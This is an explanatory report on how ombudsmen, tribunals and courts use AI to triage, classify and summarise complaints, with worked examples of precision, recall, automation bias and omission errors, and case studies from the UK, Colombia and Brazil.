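# AI triage and classification of complaints in quasi-judicial decisions: automation bias, accountability and disclosure

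## How complaints bodies decide, and where AI is now used

A quasi-judicial body is a body outside the ordinary courts that finds facts, applies rules to a dispute or complaint and gives a decision with reasons. Examples include ombudsman schemes, administrative tribunals, some regulators and the complaints panels of professions and of the press. People go to them over a refused benefit, a bank charge, a dismissal or a newspaper story, often without a lawyer. A growing number of these bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort complaints, summarise files or search past decisions, though people still sign the decisions.

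### Between a court and a government office

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is a typical ombudsman scheme. Parliament set it up under an Act of 2000 to resolve complaints against financial firms fairly, "quickly and with minimal formality" (Financial Ombudsman Service, *Modernising the Redress System*, 2026). An investigator first sends both sides an assessment. Either side can reject it and ask an ombudsman for a final decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

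Administrative tribunals hear appeals against decisions of the state. The Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, for example, hears appeals from people disputing a Department for Work and Pensions decision about a benefit, and its judges often sit with members who have medical or other specialist qualifications. According to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the tribunal changed the department's decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the appeals it cleared at a hearing between April and June 2026.

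Press complaints panels get their authority from contracts, not statute. Most large British newspaper publishers have joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation, whose Complaints Committee decides whether a newspaper has broken the Editors' Code of Practice and can require it to print a correction.

A court can hear almost any claim, applies formal rules of evidence and must follow the rulings of higher courts. A quasi-judicial body hears only the disputes that a statute or a contract assigns to it. It can often gather evidence itself, and it may decide by a looser standard, such as what is fair and reasonable. The distinction is less clear for UK tribunals, whose legal members have the title of judge.

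An official in an ordinary government office who refuses a benefit applies the department's policy on its behalf, whereas a complaints body stands between two parties. It has to hear both and give the loser an explanation that answers the points they made. That is hard for a decision-maker who hasn't taken in those points, so it matters how the file reaches that person.

### The stages of a complaint

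In an invented example, a customer complains to an ombudsman that her bank will not refund £9,000 she sent to a fraudster. She attaches sixty pages of statements, chat logs and letters. In one letter, sent a month before the fraud, she told the bank that she was seriously ill and struggling to manage her money.

At intake, staff register the complaint and check that the necessary papers are included. The next step is to check whether the complaint is admissible. It must be in time, the scheme must cover the bank, and the bank must have had a chance to answer. These checks sometimes require judgement. For example, benefit claimants usually have to ask the department to reconsider before they appeal, but the online system accepts appeals from people who have skipped that step. *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (Administrative Justice Council,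 2026) reports that, according to officials who spoke to its working group, some judges dismiss these appeals while others direct the department to reconsider first.

Classification assigns the complaint to a category, here payment fraud. The category often determines which team handles the complaint, its place in the queue and the rules the team will have in mind. Intake, admissibility and classification together make up triage, the process of deciding which complaints the body takes up, in what order, and who handles them.

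Somebody then has to identify the issues: whether the customer authorised the payment, whether the bank should have stopped it, and whether the bank knew she was vulnerable and, if so, whether that changed what it owed her. The evidence stage depends on this list, since an investigator who never asks what the bank knew about her vulnerability has no reason to request its record of her letter.

Once the evidence is in, the investigator looks at past decisions on similar frauds. These don't bind an ombudsman, but firms can learn from a run of them what to expect. In its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), the UK government cited the need to stop the Ombudsman acting as a "quasi-regulator" as a reason for reform. One ombudsman or, in other bodies, a panel then deliberates, and the written reasons come last. Real cases can return to an earlier stage because a late document reopens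 the issues or because writing the reasons shows that the decision is unsound.

AI can help at each of these points. It can sort, summarise, retrieve or recommend.

| Stage | Kind of help | In the bank complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Sort | Tell statements from letters; flag a missing form |
| Admissibility | Sort | Flag a complaint that seems out of time |
| Classification | Sort | Attach the label "payment fraud" and a level of urgency |
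| Issues | Summarise | Turn the customer's account into a list of questions |
| Evidence | Summarise | Make a two-page timeline out of sixty pages |
| Past decisions | Retrieve | Find ten earlier decisions on similar frauds |
| Deliberation | Recommend | Propose that the bank refund half |
| Reasons | Summarise or recommend | Draft the text from the ombudsman's notes, or draft it with an outcome already in it |

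The Administrative Justice Council, which advises on the administrative justice system, including tribunals, published a similar map for tribunals. Its working group proposes using software to classify documents at intake, extract timelines and key facts before the hearing, and identify precedents and key evidence for the judge. None of the proposed uses involves software recommending who should win. The map pairs each use with a control, such as a label on AI-generated summaries, compulsory human review or an audit trail.

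That omission follows a common intuition that labels, summaries and search results are office work, while a recommendation is advice that people know they may refuse. Yet a label can determine which rule the investigator has in mind, and a summary can determine which of the sixty pages anyone opens. A body could therefore forbid every recommendation and still let software influence much of what its staff decide.

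### Four ways an aid can mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists have studied it in pilots and clinicians far more than in complaints staff. In the bank complaint, an investigator might listen to the call in which the customer said that the payment worried her, but still accept an AI timeline that shows her approving it without hesitation.

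One of the two types of error that automation bias causes is the commission error, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion from an automated aid. Suppose the software labels a fraud complaint as a dispute about a purchase. The investigator accepts the label, writes to the bank about goods and delivery dates, and never considers the fraud rules.

An omission error is missing something because the aid did not point it out. Suppose an AI summary leaves out a letter showing that the bank knew about the customer's illness. The ombudsman reads the summary and only parts of the file, and never learns that the bank knew. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so someone would have to read the file, not just check the summary for false statements, to find the omission.

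Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgement to move towards the first figure or view a person sees. Suppose software suggests £150 for a customer's distress. The ombudsman thinks that is too low and awards £250, but would have awarded £500 without seeing a figure. The suggestion lowered the award even though the ombudsman did not trust it. A colleague's figure can have the same effect, and so, presumably, can the investigator's assessment that an ombudsman reads before making a final decision.

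The fair comparison for AI is with earlier complaint handling, in which tired people also skipped letters and copied each other's figures. An AI summary might well catch a letter that an overworked investigator would have missed. But it calls into question whether a human is making the decision when the person who signs is no longer able to notice the summary's mistakes.

### Why the bodies want help

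Australia's Fair Work Commission, the national tribunal for dismissals and other workplace disputes, has reported a sharp rise in its workload. An increase of over 70% in three years was still a forecast in the Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026), issued in May, but by August its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, was stating it as fact, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026). The Commission received 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April 2026, a pace about a fifth above the previous financial year's record total of 44,075.

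It is harder to establish how much of the rise AI caused. Hatcher told Victorian barristers that AI use by potential litigants was the principal cause and that this was "the only reasonable inference", as quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The general manager was more cautious in May, citing AI alongside a rise in the number of people representing themselves. Hatcher's case rests on timing, the lack of a labour-market explanation and AI-style wording across lodged documents. This is decent circumstantial evidence, but it does not separate people who filed because a chatbot made it easy from people who would have filed anyway and used a chatbot to do it.

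In Britain, employment tribunals received 14,000 single claims (those not part of a group action against an employer) between April and June 2026, up 28% on a year earlier, and disposed of only 6,100. At the end of June 70,000 were open, the highest number in the series. The tribunals' presidents consider AI "likely behind" the growing complexity of claims, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. But EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) noted that the judges' evidence is anecdotal. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer quoted by Scottish Legal News, disputes that AI is the main cause of delay, saying the tribunals had too few resources for years before chatbots were available.

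The Financial Ombudsman is adopting AI even though its caseload has fallen. It received 47,300 complaints in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400 a year before, after new fees for professional representatives came in (Credit Connect, *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*, 2026).

Staff at complaints bodies now have more to read. In evidence to a review by the financial regulator, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) described representatives who answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages, many of them inaccurate. From a small sample, it estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) reports that staff at Australia's financial complaints authority also work through long AI-written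 submissions to find the actual issues. It also describes a New Zealand tenant who used AI to claim $40,000 from a landlord and won $80.

Long files make summaries attractive. They also make it less likely that the person who signs will read what lies behind the summary.

### What the bodies use now

The widest count of AI tools in the UK is in *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review that the Nuffield Foundation commissioned and published in July 2026. It covers courts, legal advice charities and probation as well as complaints bodies. Sargeant found 45 tools, of which 27 were live, 12 were pilots and 6 were exploratory. Only seven had a published evaluation, and 22 of the 27 live tools had none. Government bodies did three of the seven evaluations, all on tools that government had built, and a vendor commissioned another. Sargeant acknowledges that some bodies may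 have tested their tools privately.

The review also recorded that developers described 17 tools as having a human check of the output and 10 as having none. For the other 18, it was unclear whether a human checked the output. These descriptions cover how the tools were designed, and nobody had observed what the human reviewers do. Sargeant found no evaluation of any UK deployment that tested whether human oversight works, and no UK study of what happens to people whose cases an AI-assisted process has triaged, advised on or decided.

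Sargeant lists the Financial Ombudsman's casework tools as in live use for summarising cases, with no published evaluation and no stated type of AI. The service's own account is brief. Its chief operating officer writes in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) that AI will support investigators and that "our decisions will remain human".

The Ombuds Group, which runs complaint schemes for rail, retail, home improvement and other trades, adopted a system called Ctrl AI in June 2026, its first use of AI in dispute resolution. *Ombuds Group adopts Ctrl AI for dispute resolution* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the companies' statements that a named handler reviews and signs off every output. Kevin Grix, the group's chief ombudsman, said that "the AI does the heavy lifting around evidence and consistency" while handlers stay in charge of every decision. But weighing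 evidence and keeping decisions consistent with earlier cases are a large part of deciding a complaint, so a handler who leaves most of that work to software has less control over the decision.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the National Health Service in England and about UK government departments, will not let AI decide a complaint that has passed triage. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) allows for automated decisions within triage, with human review as a safeguard. A complaint rejected at triage never reaches the stages where the ban applies. The policy does not prove that a tool for making such decisions exists.

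According to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, the Commission rules out generative AI for decisions under its governing Acts, and since October 2026 has disclosed that AI supports its triage of enterprise agreements (workplace deals on pay and conditions). These agreements are not complaints, but the arrangement would transfer easily to them. In the design the Commission set out in May, software flags possible problems, and specialist staff write a triage report for the Commission Member who decides.

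The use of AI is likely to grow. The Administrative Justice Council recommended in March 2026 that the courts service and the Ministry of Justice carry out a structured assessment of AI tools for tribunal appeals. It named the benefits and immigration tribunals as the best places to start, because their cases have a regular structure and similar kinds of evidence. Its working group took evidence from judges, staff, advisers and government departments but did not interview appellants, so the case for these tools comes mostly from people whose time they would save. Those people do need to save time, as the benefits tribunal had 129,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, 63% more than a year before.

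The bodies promise that a person makes or signs the decision, and some also promise that the complainant can find out that AI helped. In the bank complaint, an ombudsman could keep both promises by signing the decision and noting at the foot of it that AI prepared a summary of the file, without anyone having read the letter about the customer's illness on page 41. This leaves open whether a signature and disclosure are enough to show that a person decided the complaint.

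## Sorting complaints into categories and queues

The bank customer's complaint needs a category and a place in a queue before anyone reads her file in full. Software can do this early labelling, or pre-classification, in seconds, but Sargeant's review of UK tools found little evidence of how well it works. Better-documented systems exist at Colombia's Constitutional Court, the UK's Home Office and Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. None of these is a complaints body, but all three have used software to help choose which files get attention and how they are handled, as complaints staff do at intake.

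### From categories to queues

The body first needs a list of categories. An ombudsman scheme might have one list for subject, such as "payment fraud", "mortgage arrears" and "poor service", and another for urgency. If the software can attach only one subject label, it labels the bank customer's complaint "payment fraud" and leaves out her illness. A complaint about a new kind of wrong goes under "other" or the closest existing category.

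The oldest way to match the text of a complaint to a category is a keyword rule. For example, any complaint containing "scam" or "fraud" might go to the fraud team. Anyone can read the rule and see why a complaint got its label. But the rule would miss a complaint from a customer who writes that a man from the bank told her to move her savings, because she used neither word.

Developers train a classifier on thousands of past complaints that staff have labelled. Training adjusts the weight of each word or phrase until the output matches those labels as often as possible. The classifier may then connect "move my savings" with fraud, although nobody wrote a rule about it. It can also learn coincidental patterns in the records. The Legal Action Group, a British legal charity and publisher, warns that machine learning sometimes gives weight to facts that no rational person would consider relevant,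 and that rule-based tools leave no room for discretion.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can sort complaints using written instructions in which staff describe each category in ordinary sentences, perhaps with a few examples. The body doesn't have to assemble thousands of labelled cases, and the model usually handles unfamiliar wording. However, a small change in the instructions, or a new version of the model, can shift labels across the whole caseload, so the body still needs some labelled cases to check for this.

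A classifier normally produces a score, say 0.62 for "urgent" on a scale from 0 to 1. The body sets a threshold, and complaints that score above it go into the urgent queue. A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance only if about 62 of every 100 complaints with that score turn out to be urgent, which somebody has to check against real cases. A score from a language model needs the same check. With either method, a lower threshold puts more non-urgent complaints in the urgent queue, and a higher one leaves more urgent complaints out of it, so the body has to choose which mistake it would rather make.

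### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose a scheme receives 10,000 complaints, of which 800 are serious. Its tool correctly flags 90% of the serious ones (720) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,200 (920), for a total of 1,640 flagged complaints.

Precision is the share of flagged complaints that are serious. Recall is the share of serious complaints that the tool flags.

Precision = serious complaints flagged ÷ all complaints flagged = 720 ÷ 1,640 = 44%

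Recall = serious complaints flagged ÷ all serious complaints = 720 ÷ 800 = 90%

More than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the tool correctly classifies nine out of ten serious complaints and nine out of ten ordinary ones. Ordinary complaints outnumber serious ones by more than eleven to one, so the tenth of ordinary complaints flagged by mistake outnumber the nine-tenths of serious complaints flagged correctly. The 8,360 unflagged complaints include 80 serious ones, or about one in 105.

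Developers often quote accuracy instead, which is the share of all complaints that get the right label. Here it is 90%. A tool that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate but would miss every serious complaint.

The scheme can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but doing so increases the other. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented figures that follow the usual pattern.

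| Threshold | Serious complaints caught | False alarms | All flagged | Precision | Recall | Serious complaints missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 780 | 2,300 | 3,080 | 25% | 97.5% | 20 |
| Middle | 720 | 920 | 1,640 | 44% | 90% | 80 |
| High | 560 | 276 | 836 | 67% | 70% | 240 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one means reading 1,440 more files to find another 60 serious complaints, or 24 files for each. At half an hour a file, that is 12 hours per extra serious complaint. This would be worth doing if "serious" meant that someone was about to lose their home, but not if it meant a refund of £30.

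Staff numbers may determine the threshold before anyone debates it. If the urgent team can read only about 840 files, the scheme has to use the high threshold, whatever its policy on serious complaints. More complaints without more staff also push the threshold up.

### What triage does to waiting times

The best argument for triage is that serious complaints wait much longer on average without it. Suppose staff in the same scheme finish 100 complaints a day and, for simplicity, no new ones arrive. If they work in order of arrival, a serious complaint waits 50 working days on average. If they take the flagged complaints first, the 720 serious ones that the tool caught wait about 8 days on average and the 80 that it missed wait about 58. The average for all 800 falls to about 13 days. A body that refuses to use such a tool because it makes mistakes accepts a much longer wait for most of the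 people who need a quick answer.

Manual sorting would also get urgent cases to the front, but it takes time, and two officers may label the same letter differently. Keyword rules and trained classifiers normally give identical text the same label every time, though a language model may not. This consistency also means that a fault in the software affects every complaint of the same kind, whereas one officer's odd habit affects only that officer's files.

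The 80 missed complaints wait longer than they would have with no tool. Real bodies also receive new complaints every day. Suppose 110 arrive daily and staff still finish 100. The tool flags about 18 of the new complaints, and staff deal with those first. They then have time for only 82 of the 92 unflagged ones. The backlog grows by ten unflagged complaints a day, and the wait in that queue gets longer every month.

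Delay can defeat a complaint that nobody has rejected, because in the meantime a landlord may evict the tenant, a firm may delete the recording of a call, or the complainant may give up and accept a poor offer. A less thorough reading can have the same effect. A file marked as routine might go to a junior investigator who has twenty minutes to deal with it. The bank customer would then get a correct answer about payments that customers authorise, and nobody would ask what the bank knew about her illness. Whether a label with such effects can count as a decision is a question of law.

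### Errors that stay hidden

Staff find the 920 false alarms because they open each flagged file and move minor complaints to the ordinary queue. Nobody has a reason to look for serious complaints that the tool left unflagged, so staff do not learn about the 80 it missed. They may reasonably ask for fewer false alarms. If a manager responds by moving to the high threshold, there will be 644 fewer false alarms but 160 more missed complaints, which will not show up in any routine figures. The scheme can measure recall only if people also read a sample of the unflagged files.

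Complainants could point out some of these mistakes if they knew about the label. But according to the Legal Action Group, people affected by automated tools often see only the end of the process, such as a letter announcing an investigation, and don't know that automation was involved.

Errors in past triage can also spoil the data that developers use to train and test a tool. Suppose that in earlier years staff recognised only 600 of 800 serious complaints and filed the other 200 as routine, perhaps because those complainants did not use the words staff associate with urgency. Developers train a classifier on these records, and in the test it finds 540 of the 600 complaints recorded as serious, a measured recall of 90%. If it finds none of the other 200, its true recall is 540 out of 800, or 67.5%. A better classifier that found some of the 200 could look worse in the test, because each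 one would count as a false alarm.

The problem can grow once the tool is in use. Staff read unflagged files lightly, so they find little wrong with them. Those files then enter the next set of training data as minor complaints.

### The Home Office's sham-marriage tool

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has used a triage tool to help decide which marriages and civil partnerships to investigate as possible shams. Most of what the Legal Action Group reports about the tool comes from Public Law Project, a legal charity that sent freedom of information requests and disputed the replies from 2020 to 2022.

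The first details came from an equality impact assessment, a document in which a public body considers how a policy affects groups that discrimination law protects. It showed that the tool used eight criteria, but it identified only two: the age difference between the couple and their shared travel arrangements. The Home Office repeatedly refused to disclose the rest.

A later reply, which took nearly eight months, disclosed that the tool was a random forest classifier. This kind of classifier combines the results of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the past data. It may therefore flag a couple because of a combination of facts that no official wrote down as a rule. The reply also disclosed an ongoing concern about bias in the historic training data. If officials used to investigate some kinds of couple more than others, they will have found more shams among those couples,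 even if shams were just as common elsewhere. This does not show that the tool was biased, and testing for bias would require reliable information about couples whom officials never investigated.

A flag from this tool can lead to an investigation rather than the faster help that a flag can bring in a complaints queue. False alarms therefore harm the couple, and the main protection is an official's review of the case before the investigation starts. The impact assessment seemed to indicate that officials did not review every case that the tool marked red. In early 2023, when Public Law Project was preparing a possible court case, the Home Office replied that manual review of every red case had been compulsory since "at least the end of 2021".

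It also said the tool now used six criteria. Public Law Project never learned when or why the number had fallen from eight, or whether the two criteria it knew about were still among the six. Anything outsiders had worked out about the earlier version might no longer apply. A complaints body that changes its categories or threshold without recording the date would likewise leave its own staff unsure whether what they knew about the tool still applied.

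### PretorIA in Colombia

Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right by filing a tutela, which the judge has ten days to decide. Every tutela decision goes to the Constitutional Court, which may choose to review it. *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases* (Saavedra and Upegui, 2021) reports that the Court received 620,242 tutela files in 2019 and issued 404 decisions on tutelas it had selected, or roughly one for every 1,500 files. The numbers have grown since then, and in August 2026 the Court's president said that 5,600 were arriving every day, many of them about health care, and that clearing the backlog would take until 2028 (Semana, *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte*, 2026).

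Each month the Court draws lots to pick two justices who select the cases for review. They do not have to give reasons for each choice, and nobody can appeal it. They do not see every file. A unit with a member from each of the nine justices' offices preselects files, using short summaries written by law students. A file reaches the two justices if this unit or one of the two preselects it, or if a citizen asks for it. If they turn it down, any justice and three public authorities have 15 days to ask them to reconsider. These requests help guard against missed cases, but the citizen's request helps only people who know they can make one.

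PretorIA is the Court's software for the preselection stage. It labels lower judges' decisions with categories that the Court's own staff defined, beginning with a pilot on the right to health. Sierra Cadena (2024), who led the project at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá, counts 33 selection criteria.

As Saavedra and Upegui described it at the end of 2020, PretorIA used keyword rules and no machine learning. Staff wrote rules that placed a decision in a category if, for example, two patterns of words appeared in it and a third did not. For each decision, the software produced a summary card that listed the categories it found but did not recount the case. Staff could also search for all decisions in a category and see statistics on recurring problems.

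The design has two weaknesses that are not visible on the card. PretorIA works from what the lower judge wrote, so a fact the judge left out cannot produce a label. Its categories also come from problems the Court already knows, but one of the Court's official grounds for selecting a case is that the subject is new, and a keyword rule for novelty is hard to write. A card with few categories could therefore mean a routine case or a kind of case the Court has never seen.

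To measure performance, the Court's team labelled about 2,500 decisions by hand and compared its labels with PretorIA's. It planned to repeat this regularly with new decisions. This is a better test than checking the software against past selections, because the team read the decisions in order to label them and did not rely on what earlier selectors had noticed. It measures whether PretorIA finds the right categories, not whether the right cases reach the justices. In December 2020 the team was about to decide which categories to put into use.

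The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2026) gives an accuracy of 96% and a fall in the time needed to select urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes, but both figures are for Prometea, the Argentine system that inspired PretorIA. The Oxford page describes Prometea as in use at the Court, but Saavedra and Upegui found that the Court had only tested it, between November 2018 and January 2019, and that PretorIA left out Prometea's main function, prediction. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) also gives time savings from Argentina but none for PretorIA.

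Accounts of how the Court uses PretorIA today also conflict. According to the Oxford page, dated March 2026, PretorIA processes about 4,500 cases a day and works as a search engine, while people review each case and select cases by hand. But Erick Rincón Cárdenas, the law dean at the Universidad del Rosario, told the university's magazine that PretorIA selects the cases using the judge's criteria. He said it does not replace the judge's decision and only supports an administrative step. The Court has ruled that selection is a judicial act, not an administrative one.

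The Oxford account fits the published design better. Still, reviewing 5,600 files a day at ten minutes each would take about 117 people working eight-hour days. Unless the Court has that many reviewers, individual reviews must often be brief. If staff find most of their cases by searching categories, a miscategorized decision is unlikely to be selected, even though no software rejected it.

Selection without software also had serious faults. The Court adopted more detailed selection rules in 2015, after allegations that one of its justices had taken bribes to influence which tutelas it chose. Labels on every file could make a strange choice easier to notice, because anyone with access could compare the chosen case with others in the same category. They could also show that hundreds of people have the same problem with the same health insurer, which a student reading one file at a time might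 miss.

### Brazil's appeal-sorting systems

*Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) compares the 115,563 opinions that Brazil's Supreme Federal Court issued in 2024 with 60 from the Supreme Court of the United States. The Brazilian court copes partly by grouping cases into "general repercussion themes". It decides a legal question that many lawsuits share, and lower courts then apply the answer to all of them. This requires matching each new appeal to a theme.

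The Court introduced a system called Victor for this in 2018. Victor converted scanned documents into text, identified each document's type, and suggested to clerks which of the 27 most common themes an appeal might belong to. The Court reported that Victor was 95% accurate and saved about 22,000 working hours every six months.

The accuracy figure has the same weakness as that of the tool that never flags anything. If a few themes account for most appeals, software could be right 95% of the time and still mislabel most appeals in the rare themes. Precision and recall for each theme would reveal this. Belli and colleagues cite the Court's own launch announcement for the hours saved, so that figure can hardly come from long experience. The types of case that Victor was built for made up about 79% of the more than 700,000 lawsuits that reached the Court between 2014 and 2025, or very roughly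 24,000 every half-year, so the claimed saving is nearly an hour per appeal. That leaves time for a proper check only if matching an appeal by hand used to take well over an hour.

Belli and colleagues expect the software to simplify the clerk's task. The clerk usually has to decide only whether an appeal depends on the theme the software suggests, rather than which of the Court's themes, if any, it depends on. Belli and colleagues consider people well suited to checking such a suggestion. That seems right when the suggestion is plainly wrong, but it is less clear when an appeal resembles the suggested theme and fits another one better, since a clerk who accepts the suggestion has no need to look at the others. This mistake can harm the person appealing, because the theme determines which ruling applies.

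VitorIA, which the Court announced in 2023, groups lawsuits by the similarity of their text and does not need a fixed list of themes. This technique, called clustering, can reveal a recurring legal question before anyone has named it, which neither Victor nor keyword rules could do. It also helps the Court give similar cases the same ruling. Less information is available about VitorIA than about Victor. Belli and colleagues suggest that this may be because the Court's own staff developed VitorIA, whereas a university helped build Victor and described it in several publications. The code of a third system, RAFA, is public, but RAFA labels lawsuits by the United Nations development goals they relate to, which probably matters much less to the litigants.

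An ombudsman scheme could use clustering to find several hundred customers with the same complaint about the same bank. It would have to check that the groups reflect what happened to people rather than how they wrote about it. Chatbots now draft many complaints in similar language, so clustering may group letters about different problems together and separate a letter someone wrote themselves from others about the same problem.

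## Summarising the file and naming the issues

Once the bank customer's complaint has been categorised and queued, somebody has to find out what is in its sixty pages. A language model can briefly summarise them almost at once and list the questions the ombudsman must answer. The best evidence of how well this works comes from asylum casework, court files and experiments with law students, rather than from complaints bodies.

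### How a model shortens a file

Software first converts any scanned pages into text. The model then breaks the file's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes the summary one token at a time. At each step it calculates which token is likely to come next, given the instructions, the file and the summary so far. With a plain request for a summary, nothing requires the model to list every point in the file and check that the summary covers each one, though developers can add that step.

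A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Sixty pages fit easily into the window of most current models, but some files run to thousands of pages. The software can then cut the file, split it or search it. If it cuts the end off each document, it loses whatever the writer left until last. If it splits the file, the model summarises each part and then summarises the summaries, so a point that appears only once could be dropped at either stage. If it searches the file for pages that match a question, such as whether the bank gave a warning, it leaves out pages on subjects that no question covers.

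Staff can ask the model to identify the issues by writing the disputed questions in its own words or by choosing them from a list of known issues. Free wording works better for an unusual complaint. A fixed list makes cases easier to compare but, like fixed categories at triage, cannot capture a new kind of grievance.

### Invention, omission, merging and slant

The best-known error is hallucination, in which the AI invents information. A summary of the bank file might mention a phone call that never took place, in which the bank supposedly warned the customer. An investigator who looks for the recording will discover the mistake.

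An omission leaves no such trail. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of language models on court tasks, defines omission as leaving out facts, precedents or provisions that the legal standard depends on.

A model can also merge two grievances. Suppose the customer complains that the bank ignored her letter about her illness and, separately, that its staff were rude when she rang about the fraud. A summary might combine these as "poor support for a vulnerable customer". The letter bears on whether the bank should have stopped the payment, so that complaint could get her £9,000, while the rudeness might merit an apology. If the two are treated as one issue, an apology can seem to settle both. Merging can be appropriate, and judges do it when two points depend on the same question, but a person should make that decision.

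The summary can also restate the complaint in terms that favour one side. "The customer ignored a warning" and "the bank showed a warning that the caller had told her to expect" may describe the same event. Banks employ people who write replies in the language of the rules, and a model may well reuse their wording more readily than a distressed customer's. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured similar changes in summaries of news interviews and product reviews. Most of the models tested changed the framing, for example from negative to neutral, in about 15% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. Those models are old, and the texts were not legal. A complaints body could copy the method in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), which compares a neutral summary of a court decision with one written for a particular side and lists the legal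 points that the second one drops.

The complainant's own words can cause the slant. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept a mistaken legal premise from someone without a lawyer and build its answer on it. If the bank customer writes that she "authorised" the payment, meaning only that she pressed the button, the model may record authorisation as an agreed fact. The ombudsman would then not decide whether she authorised the payment, an issue on which she might have won.

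### A grievance that disappears

Suppose nearly all of the customer's three-page covering letter describes the fraud and the bank's refusal to refund her. Near the end she adds that after she reported the fraud, the bank froze her account for nineteen days, her rent went unpaid, and nobody would tell her when she could use the account again. This is a second grievance, which would stand even if the bank were right about the refund.

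The rest of the file is mostly about the payment, because the bank's reply deals with nothing else. The model produces this summary:

> The customer sent £9,000 to a fraudster who posed as the bank's security team. She reported the fraud the next day. The bank refused a refund because she had approved the payment after seeing an on-screen warning. She says the warning was unclear and asks for her money back with interest.

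All four sentences of the summary are true. They name both sides, give the bank's reason and the customer's answer to it, and say what she wants. A careful investigator could check each one against the file and approve the summary. To find the missing grievance, the investigator would have to start from the letter and check whether the summary includes each of its points.

The later steps make the gap harder to see. The model writes the list of issues from the same material, and the list covers whether the warning was adequate and whether the bank should have stopped the payment. The investigator questions the bank on those points, and the bank answers. The summary, the list of issues and the answers in the file now all describe the dispute in the same way, and a new reader would find that consistency reassuring.

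At the Financial Ombudsman, the customer would see the investigator's assessment and could object that it omits the frozen account. She might also assume that the ombudsman had considered the point and found it unimportant. At a body that issues only a final decision, she would learn of the omission when the case was over.

### How often newer models leave things out

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 American civil rights cases, most filed in 2025. The shortest files were about 32,000 tokens, roughly the size of the bank file, and the longest were about 512,000. Experts had written a summary of each case, which takes one to four hours. The test compared the models' summaries with the experts' on 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedy sought.

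The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6% and a recall of 55.3%. Ten of the 12 models had a precision at least ten points higher than their recall, and Dou and colleagues conclude that omission is a bigger problem than invention. A true detail that the expert chose to leave out also counted against a model's precision, so a third of the content was not necessarily false. The models did well on simple items such as the filing date and badly on rare ones such as settlements. Scores generally fell as files got longer. When software instead filled in the checklist by going through the documents piece by piece, recall was on average 28 points higher than for the leading models' summaries. A complaints body could therefore reduce omissions by changing the procedure, without waiting for a better model, but its checklist would still need room for unexpected grievances.

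Naming the issues is a separate skill from summarising the file. *LexIssue* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 430 Chinese civil cases, in which legal experts had identified 1,303 disputed issues, about three per case. Each model read both sides' positions and listed the issues, and its score combined precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.70. When software gave the models five likely issues from a prepared list for that type of case, GPT-5.2's score rose to 0.63 but Gemini's barely improved. Longer instructions explaining what a legal issue is lowered GPT-5.2's score to 0.48, so a quasi-judicial body shouldn't assume that more guidance will help.

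Some apparent errors are differences in wording or in how finely a list divides the dispute. Another model checked whether two descriptions referred to the same issue, and it was right about 85% of the time. But the task was easier than naming the issues in a real complaint. Xie and colleagues could not get the parties' original papers, so they used a model to reconstruct them from the judge's account, which already left out much of the muddle that a customer's letter would contain.

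*TriBench-Ko* suggests that a second model used to check the first one's summary may pass it even when something important is missing. It tested whether 13 models could tell if statements, such as a candidate summary of a judgment, were correct. Some of the incorrect statements were good summaries with something important cut out, and omission was one of the models' main weaknesses.

Stronger models than these are now available, and they probably miss less, but the omission rate would have to fall a long way before a body could rely on a summary instead of the file. If a tool dropped a grievance in only 2% of complaints, a scheme with 10,000 complaints a year would still overlook a grievance in 200 of them.

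### The Home Office pilots

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, ran the fullest public test of AI summaries in government casework when it piloted two tools in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises transcripts of claimants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in different countries. Both use OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Sargeant. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who had each tool with colleagues who did not.

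| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each round | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
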